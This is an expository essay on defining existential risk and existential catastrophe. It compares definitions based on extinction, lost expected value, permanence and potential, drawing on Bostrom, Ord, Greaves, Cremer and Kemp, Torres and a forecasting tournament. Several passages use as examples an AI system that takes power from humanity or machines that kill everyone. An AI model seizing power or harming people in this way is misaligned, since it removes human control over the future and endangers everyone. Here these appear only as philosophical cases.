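# Defining existential risk without contested values: extinction, recoverability and option value

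## What existential risk means and where values enter the definition

An existential risk is a risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity's future or ruin it for good. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and a worldwide tyranny that is never overthrown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, and a small field of philosophers and risk researchers now studies the subject. They agree about most of the examples, but have found it harder to say what the examples have in common without first saying which futures are worth having, which people disagree about.

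An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a research group's guide to the vocabulary, quotes a published model in which each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Treating existential catastrophe as another name for extinction is a more consequential mistake. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls human extinction "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an existential catastrophe. One of its examples is an AI system that takes power from humanity and creates a future worth almost nothing, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people keep giant pandas.

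### The three standard definitions

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives what is probably the most cited definition. A risk is existential if it threatens either to bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to a premature end or to destroy, drastically and for good, "its potential for desirable future development".

"Premature" here means before technological maturity, Bostrom's term for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. If humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe has run down, Bostrom counts that as an existential success. "Earth-originating intelligent life" deliberately covers more than *Homo sapiens*. Our descendants might change so much that biologists would class them as a different species, but this need not be a catastrophe, because the biological species concept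 does not correspond to "what we have reason to value". The extinction half of the definition, which looks most like plain biology, therefore already involves a value judgement.

The 2002 wording covered outcomes that would annihilate such life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", without specifying what the potential was for. The later version added the word "desirable", which helps exclude losses of potential that aren't bad. For example, a civilization that has permanently lost the capacity to run death camps has lost some of its potential, but nobody would call that a catastrophe.

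*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction needs no separate mention, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. For this reason, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) treats Ord's definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent. Ord also sorts the ways of losing our potential by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world where civilization survives in a terrible form it cannot escape. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of the field, notes that the media keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as though it were the chance of extinction alone.

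Ord defines "humanity" as broadly as Bostrom does. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he includes any new kinds of moral agents that we create, and adds that the value of what humanity does depends partly on its effects on non-humans. Ord counts humanity's potential as destroyed when the greater part of it is gone and very little remains, but he leaves the exact threshold vague.

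The definition can therefore apply even when nothing looks like a disaster. Ord argues that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilization, locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may be catastrophic in the long term. His argument depends on our potential greatly exceeding what we have now, and judging whether it does requires a view about how good the alternatives would be.

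Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had earlier proposed a different definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, counting any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value" as an existential catastrophe. They were responding to a problem case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to say that the potential for a desirable future has not been destroyed, since this is just the sort of event people want to avoid when they try to avoid existential catastrophes. But if we say it has been destroyed and humanity then escapes, the loss turns out not to have been permanent. They traced the problem to treating potential as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees.

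Expected value is a weighted average. One takes each possible future, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the results. Greaves makes the "large fraction" precise by using immediate, painless extinction as the yardstick. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

where EV is the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(C) is its expected value supposing that C happens, EV(X) is its expected value supposing that humanity dies out at once, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent but allows that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

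In an invented example, a free future is worth 100, and extinction and life under the regime are both worth 0. Humanity begins with an 80 per cent chance of the free future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, so the expected value is 80. The regime then takes over, leaving a 1 per cent chance of escape to the free future, and the expected value drops to 1, a loss of nearly 99 per cent. If the escape route later closes, the expected value falls to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that, on their definition, the takeover and the loss of the escape route are separate existential catastrophes.

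Now suppose that someone rates life under the regime at 5 instead of 0. The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe, because the expected value falls from 80 to 5.95, a loss of about 93 per cent. Closing the escape route no longer does, because it lowers the expected value only from 5.95 to 5, a loss of about 16 per cent. The regime and the odds of escape are the same in both calculations, so whether humanity suffers one existential catastrophe or two depends on how much life under the regime is worth.

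Cotton-Barratt and Ord say explicitly that by "value" they mean simply whatever we care about and want in the world. In a discussion of their report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the definition "transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'". The reader said that, under such a definition, an irrefutable discovery that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. Someone defending the report replied that the verdict does depend on one's moral framework, and that this is appropriate.

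### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom also divides existential risks into four classes, which show more clearly than the one-sentence definition when identifying an existential risk requires value judgments as well as facts.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An asteroid impact kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilization collapses, and a resource it would need for rebuilding is gone for good |
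| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich world that nobody experiences |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | A hostile extraterrestrial civilization destroys ours |

Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination have normative ones. The phrase "dismally and irremediably flawed" contains both kinds of criteria. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw afterwards, which is a factual question, though a hard one. "Dismally" means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and judging that requires a scale of value as well as observation. One of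 Bostrom's examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without some other crucial ingredient of the best possible future. Someone who thinks only happiness matters would deny that any such ingredient exists.

Values enter the standard definitions through a few words. "Desirable" and "value" are openly evaluative, and "dismally" requires a judgment about what counts as dismal. "Potential" also depends on values, though it sounds like a neutral term for what could happen. Humanity's possible futures include horrors as well as successes, so anyone who uses the word has to decide which possibilities count and how to weigh them. Ord deliberately leaves that undecided.

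### Descriptive and evaluative definitions

Cremer and Kemp supply a good test case in which people live sustainably and equitably on Earth for the next billion years but never make another major technological advance. Two observers, Ada and Ben, agree on every fact about this world. Ada believes the best futures contain richer kinds of minds than ours, spread across many star systems, and that this world achieves only a small fraction of what was possible. Ben believes a good future is one in which people treat each other fairly and live within their planet's means, and that this one is about as good as futures get.

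If an existential catastrophe is the loss of most of the attainable value, Ada must say that one has occurred and Ben must say that it hasn't. Studying the place for another century wouldn't bring them closer to agreement, because neither is missing any information. Ord's wording leads to the same disagreement once each of them interprets "potential" according to their own values.

Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation gives a different result. Its criterion is whether humanity reaches technological maturity, and both observers can see that it never does, so they have to agree that an existential catastrophe has occurred. Ben can still think the outcome was good, since Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. Cremer and Kemp object that this scheme puts the billion peaceful years in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and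 suspect that many people would find this hard to accept.

This is the difference between evaluative and descriptive definitions. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, such as good, desirable or valuable. By that test, definitions in terms of premature extinction are descriptive and definitions in terms of lost value are not. Definitions in terms of potential depend on how potential is defined, though Greaves thinks the more plausible ways of defining it are at least partly evaluative. Neither kind of definition removes moral disagreement. Under an evaluative definition, Ada and Ben agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events count as one. A descriptive definition lets them agree on which events count, but they still disagree about how bad those events are. Greaves does not find either arrangement clearly better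 for discussion, but other authors have stronger preferences.

Many words are hard to sort because they both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call the concepts they express thick, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "generous", "cruel" and "tactful" as standard examples. Calling someone cruel describes roughly how they behave and condemns it. "Dystopia" and "ruination" seem to be similar. Bostrom compares existential risk itself to "democracy": anyone can see without making a value judgement that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but classifying some other cases requires taking a stand on a normative question.

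A definition can also depend on someone's values even if it contains no evaluative words. Greaves describes how an author can start from an evaluative definition, ask which actual events would fall under it, and then replace the evaluative language with a description of those events. The resulting definition may contain only facts, but the author has used their own moral and empirical beliefs to choose which facts to include. Technological maturity is arguably an example. One can check whether a civilization has reached it without asking whether that is good, but using it to separate success from failure makes sense mainly to someone who thinks, as Ada does, that most of what is worth having comes after it.

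An evaluative judgement need not be controversial. Bostrom's example is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by great technological capabilities that go unused. Calling that future dismal is a value judgement that hardly anyone would dispute. A value-minimal definition is therefore a possible aim, and a more modest one than a purely descriptive definition. It may contain or presuppose some value judgements, so long as it relies on as few contested ones as possible.

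Three definitions that try to avoid contested values recur in the literature. The simplest equates existential catastrophe with extinction, meaning the end of humanity and all its descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out this definition before giving their own. The second draws on Ord's description of a failed world "with no way back" and counts any loss from which humanity cannot recover, whether or not people survive it. The third counts the loss of open options, together with the loss of what Bostrom describes as our ability to recognize value and steer the future accordingly. The idea of open options is credited to Daniel Dewey in the LessWrong discussion.

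## Why some authors want values out of the definition

People who ask for a neutral definition of existential catastrophe can want different things. A scientist may want to establish whether an event qualifies without first settling an ethical question. A diplomat may want a list of outcomes that every government would agree to prevent. Someone chairing a debate on whether human extinction would be bad needs a definition that doesn't decide the debate in advance. A definition that suits one may be useless to the others, so it helps to have a separate test for each purpose.

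### Three tests of neutrality

A definition passes the *application test* if people can tell, without making a value judgement, whether an event falls under it. It passes the *agreement test* if the events it covers are bad according to nearly every moral view. It passes the *open-verdict test* if someone can consistently accept that an event was an existential catastrophe but deny that it was bad.

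Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation passes the application test, because Ada and Ben, the two observers of the billion peaceful years, agree that it applies. It also passes the open-verdict test, because Ben can call the outcome good without contradicting himself. But it fails the agreement test, because plenty of people would presumably side with Ben.

Conversely, a description can be value-laden but largely uncontroversial, such as "a future in which everyone leads a wretched life". Deciding whether a life is wretched takes a value judgement, and it would be odd to call everyone's life wretched and then deny that this was bad. Yet nearly every moral view would condemn such a future.

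The agreement test requires a single list of events that Ada and Ben both deplore, and a definition in terms of lost value doesn't supply one. Ada and Ben each use their own values to decide which events count as a loss of most expected value, so each will deplore every event on their own list, but their lists will differ.

Bostrom regards the criteria for extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive and the criteria for his other two classes as normative, so only extinction and stagnation pass the application test. All four classes should pass the open-verdict test, because he doesn't make an existential catastrophe bad by definition. This includes flawed realization, even though its criterion contains the word "dismally". Suppose a civilization settles for a small fraction of what it could have achieved because every more ambitious path carried a high risk of mass suffering. Its future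 might be dismal compared with what was possible and still be the right one to choose.

### The case for a descriptive definition

People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, but as Greaves points out, it doesn't follow that the definition has to mention badness. Similarly, doctors study cancer because it harms people, but they diagnose it by looking at cells.

Greaves reports two possible reasons for preferring a descriptive definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had each suggested in correspondence that such a definition might have advantages, even though they had themselves published the definition in terms of lost expected value. One reason is that some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language, so a definition without it might make existential risk easier to discuss there. Scientists in those settings need a definition that passes the application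 test, but they don't have to agree about ethics.

*Extinction of the human species*, a scientific review from 2025, avoids the evaluative part of Bostrom's definition by choosing a narrower topic. It quotes the definition, notes that it covers irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios" as well as extinction, and then considers only scenarios that bear on extinction. As a result, "existential risk" and "extinction risk" become interchangeable within the review, which invites the same confusion as press reports that present Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction.

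Greaves recommends a similar division of labour. The concept of existential catastrophe can stay evaluative, and ethical discussion can prompt separate studies, in plainer terms, of the events that seem most likely to fall under it. Her example is lock-in scenarios involving artificial intelligence. A researcher could estimate how long a dictatorship with advanced surveillance would last without deciding whether to call it an existential catastrophe. This works well for a team studying one scenario, but less well for anyone estimating total existential risk, who needs a single rule about which scenarios to add up.

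The other reason is that, under an evaluative definition, people who agree on every probability can report different levels of existential risk because they disagree about values. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that humanity faces a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of permanent stagnation. Both think extinction would mean losing most attainable value, but only Ada thinks stagnation would. If an existential catastrophe is a loss of most attainable value, Ada reports a risk of 25 per cent and Ben reports 5 per cent. Someone who saw only these totals might well think Ada was more pessimistic about what will happen. Under a descriptive definition, Ada and Ben would report the same number, and their moral disagreement would appear separately, when they discussed how bad each outcome was.

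### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Cremer and Kemp make a much harsher case against value-laden definitions. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they regard as the field's original and most influential way of thinking. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in exploring forms of life beyond the present human one. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, no matter who has it or when they live. Strong longtermists believe that, at least in some situations, we may be obliged to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the long-run future. Anyone who accepts all three positions will tend to think that a technologically advanced future full of happy minds matters enormously, and that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe.

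Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the first survey covers only philosophers and the second only members of one association. As Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

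Cremer and Kemp also concede that an unusual moral view may be correct. They argue that relying on a single such view is dangerous when nobody knows which view is correct, especially in a field with growing political influence. They point out that a vision-setting report from the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, and that a think tank has passed the field's advice to the British government. In the 2024 version of their paper, they conclude that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system".

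This is mainly a complaint about the agreement test. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's scheme centres on the failure to reach and keep technological maturity. Observers can check for that failure without making a value judgement. More factual wording wouldn't satisfy Cremer and Kemp, because they object to using technological maturity as the mark of success.

Cremer and Kemp also object that definitions can hide assumptions. Ord's "potential" and the "value" in the expected-value definition have no fixed content, so in theory people with any moral outlook could use them, but Cremer and Kemp argue that authors fill them in with their own ideals. They note how much attention the last chapter of *The Precipice* gives to expansion into space, and ask why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should share its picture of what humanity could become. A defender of Ord could reply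 that he can describe one attractive future without making it part of the definition. That seems fair as a point about the wording, but anyone who uses the definition to identify actual risks still has to decide what counts as potential.

Another complaint is that two analysts could start from the same definition and reach different results. Cremer and Kemp ask how severe the destruction of potential must be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable the event must be before it counts as an existential risk. The standard definitions leave these questions open. They say that whether an analysis looks reasonable therefore depends on whether the person judging it shares the analyst's assumptions.

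Greaves, by contrast, thinks it desirable for the phrase "a large fraction" to be vague, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Separating the threshold from the scale makes the two positions easier to compare. An author can make the threshold precise by naming a number, such as 90 per cent of expected value, but must still choose the scale of value on which to measure the loss. Descriptive definitions can have vague thresholds too. "The death of a large part of humanity" contains no evaluative word, but two analysts could easily apply it differently. Definitions of global catastrophic risk sometimes set a figure for this reason, such as the loss of a tenth of the world's population.

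Cremer and Kemp's main illustration is artificial intelligence, which Ord considers the largest source of existential risk this century. They criticize him for relying on a survey of machine learning researchers and for recommending research into safe advanced AI rather than a delay or halt to its development. But these are mostly disagreements about evidence and policy, which two people could have even if they both defined existential catastrophe only as extinction. Their more general remark about technological progress fits the complaint better. They say a transhumanist will see slowing it down as a risk, while other people will see speeding it up as one.

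### Separating the ethics from the science

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to divide the subject into four fields. The questions about nuclear war in the last column are invented illustrations.

| Field | What it studies | A question it might ask about nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Whether and why human extinction would be good or bad | If the war killed everyone, would the loss of future generations matter, or only the deaths? |
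| Existential ethics | How good or bad different forms of society would be, now and in the far future | Would a small farming society of survivors be a failure? |
| Catastrophic risks | What contributes to global catastrophes, and how probable they are | How likely is a war that causes a worldwide famine? |
| Extinction risks | What contributes to human extinction, including global catastrophes, and how probable it is | How likely is it that nobody survives the famine? |

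Some authors regard catastrophic and extinction risks as suited to scientific analysis, and the ethical questions they raise as mainly philosophical. On this view, scientists can estimate the chance of a famine even if philosophers disagree about future generations.

The division does not produce a neutral definition of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp leave the question of what would constitute an existential risk to existential ethics, where people argue openly about which futures are worth having, while scientists study catastrophe and extinction. If a catastrophe means a large loss of life, neither scientific field would cover a world dictatorship that took power without much bloodshed and lasted for ever, although its probability is a factual matter that somebody ought to study.

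Cremer and Kemp say that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden, and that judging whether a preventive measure is proportionate requires some existential ethics. In a footnote they suggest that, as a first step, it may be easier to specify dystopias that we should avoid under most theories of value than to develop a widely shared idea of humanity's potential. A list of such dystopias could pass the agreement test even if some of the words on it, such as "oppression", were evaluative.

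Other authors single out extinction for different reasons. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, though they acknowledge that philosophers use the term more broadly. They propose this because public debate about AI concentrates on extinction, while people on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without clear distinctions. This argument depends on current usage, so it would lose its force if the debate moved on to permanent dictatorship.

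*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as three separate endpoints. It defines extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. This separation helps the analysis because evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not yet evidence that it could kill everyone. Someone who predicts extinction also has to explain why scattered populations would fail to survive and adapt. But only the definition of extinction clearly passes the application test. Collapse involves losing the capacity for a "viable" human future, and disempowerment means losing "meaningful" influence over civilization's course. Both words seem to require some judgement about what sort of future or influence is good enough.

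### The case against

Greaves is not convinced that either of the reasons she reports favours a descriptive definition. She replies to the one about moral disagreement that a descriptive definition only moves the disagreement from which events count to how bad they are. If Ada and Ben sit on a committee with money to spend on preventing existential catastrophes, a descriptive definition lets them agree that permanent stagnation is one, but Ben will then ask why they should spend anything on preventing it. Under an evaluative definition, they would have had the same argument earlier, when deciding whether stagnation counted as an existential catastrophe. A descriptive definition seems more useful than an evaluative one for estimating probabilities together, but less useful for setting priorities, where people want the label to identify what they should prevent.

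Extinction looks like the most promising basis for a definition that passes all three tests, and Cremer and Kemp expect most people to agree that it is bad. They observe that even philosophers who care little about the billions yet to be born have reasons to oppose it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause. But people who agree that extinction is bad still disagree widely about how bad it is. Finneron-Burns's objection would presumably have much less force if extinction happened painlessly and without anyone knowing.

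Greaves thinks it is controversial whether premature extinction would be bad at all. Total utilitarians, who add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, have an obvious reason to think it would be terrible. The implications of person-affecting views are less clear, because these views roughly judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, and people who never exist cannot lose anything. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not count extinction as a loss. Some writers also believe that humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without us. These may be minority positions, but they mean that extinction only comes close to passing the agreement test.

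The dispute also affects Greaves's own definition, which uses extinction as its yardstick. Suppose someone thinks that extinction would lower the expected value of the future by 1, on a scale where a lasting world tyranny would lower it by 50. If the threshold is 90 per cent of the loss from extinction, any event that lowers expected value by more than 0.9 counts as an existential catastrophe, even one this person considers minor. Greaves acknowledges that people with such views would need a different yardstick. If their reason is the harm that humans do to animals, for example, they could measure losses against the value of human lives alone. She also notes that many of them would still want a concept of existential catastrophe, since they could regard a totalitarian takeover as one. Defining the term as extinction would exclude that takeover.

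Greaves also observes that replacing evaluative language with a description of the most important cases often narrows a definition. She considers this a possible advantage, because it can focus attention on those cases. But the definition then excludes anything its author considered too unlikely to mention.

Greaves illustrates this with the word "permanent". In her example, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, all of whom live in unrelieved torment. They outnumber everyone we would expect to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, this reduces expected value as much as extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe under a definition based on lost expected value, but not under one that also requires the loss to be permanent. Greaves is willing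 to accept that result because the case is unrealistic and the requirement directs attention to the outcomes people actually worry about, and she includes the requirement in her preferred definition. But this justifies excluding the case by its low probability rather than its severity, so someone who thought short bursts of extreme suffering were a real danger would have reason to object.

The same condition, permanence, can also narrow the definition in ways its author may not have intended. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, welcomed the condition because it excludes human extinction whenever another intelligent and sentient species later evolves. Grilo put the chance that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would be existential at about 0.05 per cent. The formula appears to assume that such a species would typically take 132 million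 years to evolve and would have a billion years in which to do so. Although the biology behind those numbers is very uncertain, on this reading "permanent" removes most cases of human extinction, the standard example of an existential catastrophe, from the definition. The reading also depends on a value judgement, since Grilo expects the new species to be roughly as good as humans.

Cremer and Kemp also warn that an attempt at neutrality can mask values instead of removing them, sometimes without the researcher noticing. This warning applies to their own side of the argument too. Bostrom's commitment to transhumanist values is at least visible, so readers can knowingly reject it. Cremer and Kemp are concerned with abstract terms such as "potential", but values can be even harder to spot in a purely factual criterion, because it contains no word like "desirable" to alert the reader. For the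 same reason, scholars who study only extinction should explain why they chose it and not permanent tyranny. Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, which is possible under any of these definitions.

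## Extinction as the whole definition

The simplest way to keep contested values out of the definition is to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord phrase this version as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They consider it a natural place to draw the line and easy to understand, since nobody needs a theory of the good life to tell whether anyone is alive. But "our descendants" could mean future members of our species, whatever our species evolves into, or machines we build. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which of these should count.

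### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Greaves begins with the narrowest definition of an existential catastrophe, "the extinction of the human species". She then rewords it each time it gives the wrong answer.

The first problem is timing. Humanity will die out eventually whatever we decide, if only because the universe will run down. Greaves therefore adds the word "premature", but she doesn't say what extinction has to be earlier than. Under a purely physical standard, extinction is premature whenever humanity could have lasted longer, so a civilization that flourished for a trillion years and died out a century before it had to would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Most people would presumably say that it had lasted long enough, which is a value judgement. Bostrom's standard, technological maturity, is easier to check, but choosing it also requires a judgement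 about what humanity ought to achieve before it ends. Ben, the observer who values fairness and sustainability, might think a billion peaceful years were enough without technological maturity.

The word "species" is also a problem, because our descendants could become a different species without any catastrophe, as Bostrom noted. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagines that natural selection produces, over millions of years, a successor called *Gedanken experimentus* that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. Its arrival would be a catastrophe under a definition that mentions only our species. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

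Greaves thinks that, like gradual evolution, our replacement by a rival species or an artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacement had the two features that make humans special. One is sentience, the capacity for experience, because humans have a much higher capacity for well-being than members of most other species. The other is intelligence, because it has let us develop technology that raises populations and living standards, and gives us the only realistic prospect of settling beyond Earth. Both reasons concern the amount of welfare in the future. Someone who values humanity for its traditions, its art or its relationship with God might pick out other features, and might not accept an intelligent and happy replacement.

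Greaves considers "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" but rejects "on Earth". If Earth became uninhabitable and people lived equally well on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe, because in her view where people live has no moral importance in itself. She also thinks our extinction should count even if an unrelated alien civilization survived, because she is interested in how much value is lost, not in what share of the universe's value it represents. She settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

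Greaves classes this definition as purely descriptive, since none of its words means good or bad. But she settled the wording by asking which outcomes would be bad. In a footnote, she says it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. She accepts that it need not be an existential catastrophe if an AI without sentience replaced us and then created such beings. Her final wording doesn't handle this case well, because intelligent, sentient life from Earth would have gone extinct if even a day passed between the last human death and the creation of the new beings.

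The new wording is also harder to apply. There is no agreed test for whether a machine is sentient, so two observers who shared all their values could watch machines replace humanity and still disagree about whether an extinction had occurred. "Intelligent" is vague too. Torres asks what we should say if a decades-long volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees, which surely have some intelligence. Greaves's reasons for caring about intelligence suggest that chimpanzees don't have enough, because they have no prospect of building a technological civilization. But that makes technology part of the meaning of "intelligent", and people like Ben may ask why it should be.

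### Whose extinction counts

Counting successors also creates the opposite problem. In another of Torres's stories, scientists upload a religious extremist's mind to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies make themselves vastly more intelligent while keeping the extremist's beliefs. They kill every human, then settle the cosmos and "generally live happily ever after". Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and prospered, so on that definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

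*Beyond Existential Risk* considers the principle that we should maximize the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. It points out that this principle would not lead to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because a civilization that humans had started would continue even if AI systems killed everyone. The paper doesn't endorse the principle, but the same result follows for anyone who defines extinction this broadly.

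Greaves's requirement of sentience helps with some of these cases. If machines kill us, the definition applies only if the machines have no experiences, because only then has intelligent, sentient life ended. That distinction makes sense from an impartial point of view, but it probably wouldn't matter to the people about to die.

Torres tentatively suggests specifying the group at risk as "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This gives the intended answer in both stories, because we would be glad to become *Gedanken experimentus* and would not want the extremist's copies to replace us. But the definition then depends directly on what we value, so two people who care about different successors would again list different existential catastrophes.

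Cremer and Kemp would rather study *Homo sapiens* than the fate of Earth-originating intelligent life, which they regard as a different subject and doubt belongs under existential risk. Scientists can investigate an existing species empirically and ask its members what sort of future they want, which they can't do with posthumans who don't yet exist. The difference is starkest if everyone chooses to become posthuman. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, whereas Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe.

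For many hazards, the choice of definition makes no practical difference. An asteroid or a nuclear winter that killed every human would leave no successors, assuming we don't count chimpanzees, so it would be extinction under either definition. Natural selection is also too slow to produce a new human species in the next few centuries. The choice matters for technologies that could replace or transform us, chiefly artificial intelligence and human enhancement. A researcher who studies supervolcanoes can use the species definition without worrying much about thought experiments, but someone adding up the risks from every source has to consider them.

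### Extinction in law and forecasting

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a US law codified in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, defines "existential risk" as the possibility of an outcome that would lead to human extinction. The definition doesn't include the word "premature" or mention successors. The Act defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" much more broadly, to include threats that may cause the failure of critical infrastructure or "significant harm to human civilization". A threat can therefore fall under this second definition even if it poses little risk of human extinction.

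The research organisation RAND (2024) carried out a risk assessment under the Act and found that "human extinction" was itself open to interpretation. RAND notes that some people would say humanity had survived even if people uploaded their minds to computers or some manipulative force took away their free will, because today's humans would have given rise to the resulting beings. Others think humanity's survival requires meaningful agency, a bodily life within a recognizable human culture, or even the preservation of the planet on which we evolved. RAND didn't choose between these views, and interpreted existential risk as involving consequences beyond the number of deaths, such as effects on well-being and the stability of institutions. This seems sensible for emergency planners, who need to know about a worldwide famine whether or not anyone survives it. But it gives up the main attraction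 of an extinction definition, which is having only one outcome to look for.

Forecasters need more precision, since a vague question can't be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the results of a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament's questions defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. They also gave dates, such as 2100, so nobody had to decide whether an extinction was premature.

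For questions about how long humanity would last and how many people would be born, the organisers also defined "human". As Williams reports in a summary of the tournament, humans had to be biological creatures that met at least one of these conditions:

- An unbroken chain of live births connects them to humans alive in 2022.
- They could mate with humans from 2022 and produce viable offspring.
- At least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify them as *Homo*.

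Defining humanity by biological descent answers most questions about successors without requiring us to judge whether they are good. *Gedanken experimentus* counts as human because of its ancestry, and the extremist's digital copies don't count because they aren't biological. The same rules exclude a peaceful society of conscious uploads whose members all chose to leave their bodies. If our descendants evolved over millions of years into creatures with the minds of rabbits, they would still count as human.

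The following table compares the answers that three definitions give. The last column combines the tournament's population threshold with its definition of "human".

| What happens | No members of *Homo sapiens* left | Greaves's final version | Tournament rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans evolve into a wiser species | Extinction | Not extinction | Not extinction |
| Humans evolve into creatures with rabbits' minds | Extinction | Extinction | Not extinction |
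| Everyone willingly becomes a conscious digital mind | Extinction | Not extinction | Extinction |
| Conscious machines kill everyone and prosper | Extinction | Not extinction | Extinction |
| A volcanic winter spares only chimpanzees | Extinction | Depends whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough | Extinction |
| A plague leaves 4,000 people alive | Not extinction | Not extinction | Extinction |

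The definition of "human" affects how to read the forecasts. The median superforecaster expected human extinction in the year 15,000, and the median expert in 6261. But Williams reports that participants disagreed about whether technological change would lead to posthuman beings. Someone who expected us all to become digital minds by the year 15,000 could give the same answer as someone who expected a plague to kill us all, because both would count as extinction under the tournament's rules.

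### What a number settles

A threshold of 5,000 people prevents arguments over whether humanity is extinct when a few people survive. Suppose a catastrophe killed everyone except a few submarine crews and the staff of a polar research station. Without a threshold, humanity wouldn't be extinct until the last of them died, perhaps decades later. With the threshold, observers who agreed on the number of survivors would also have to agree that humanity was extinct.

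People who agreed on the number of survivors could still disagree about whether humanity was finished. Four thousand people living together with seeds and tools might have billions of descendants, while 20,000 people scattered in groups of fifty might all be dead within a century. If extinction means falling below a threshold between those two numbers, the first case is an extinction and the second isn't one yet. The threshold presumably reflects a guess about how small a population can get before it is doomed, but a population's fate would also depend on where the survivors were and what they had with them.

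According to *Extinction of the human species*, the scientific review that uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. This test is closer than a head count to what most people mean by extinction, but it would be difficult to apply soon after a disaster because it requires a prediction about the survivors. Counting them would be quicker but more likely to give the wrong answer about humanity's fate.

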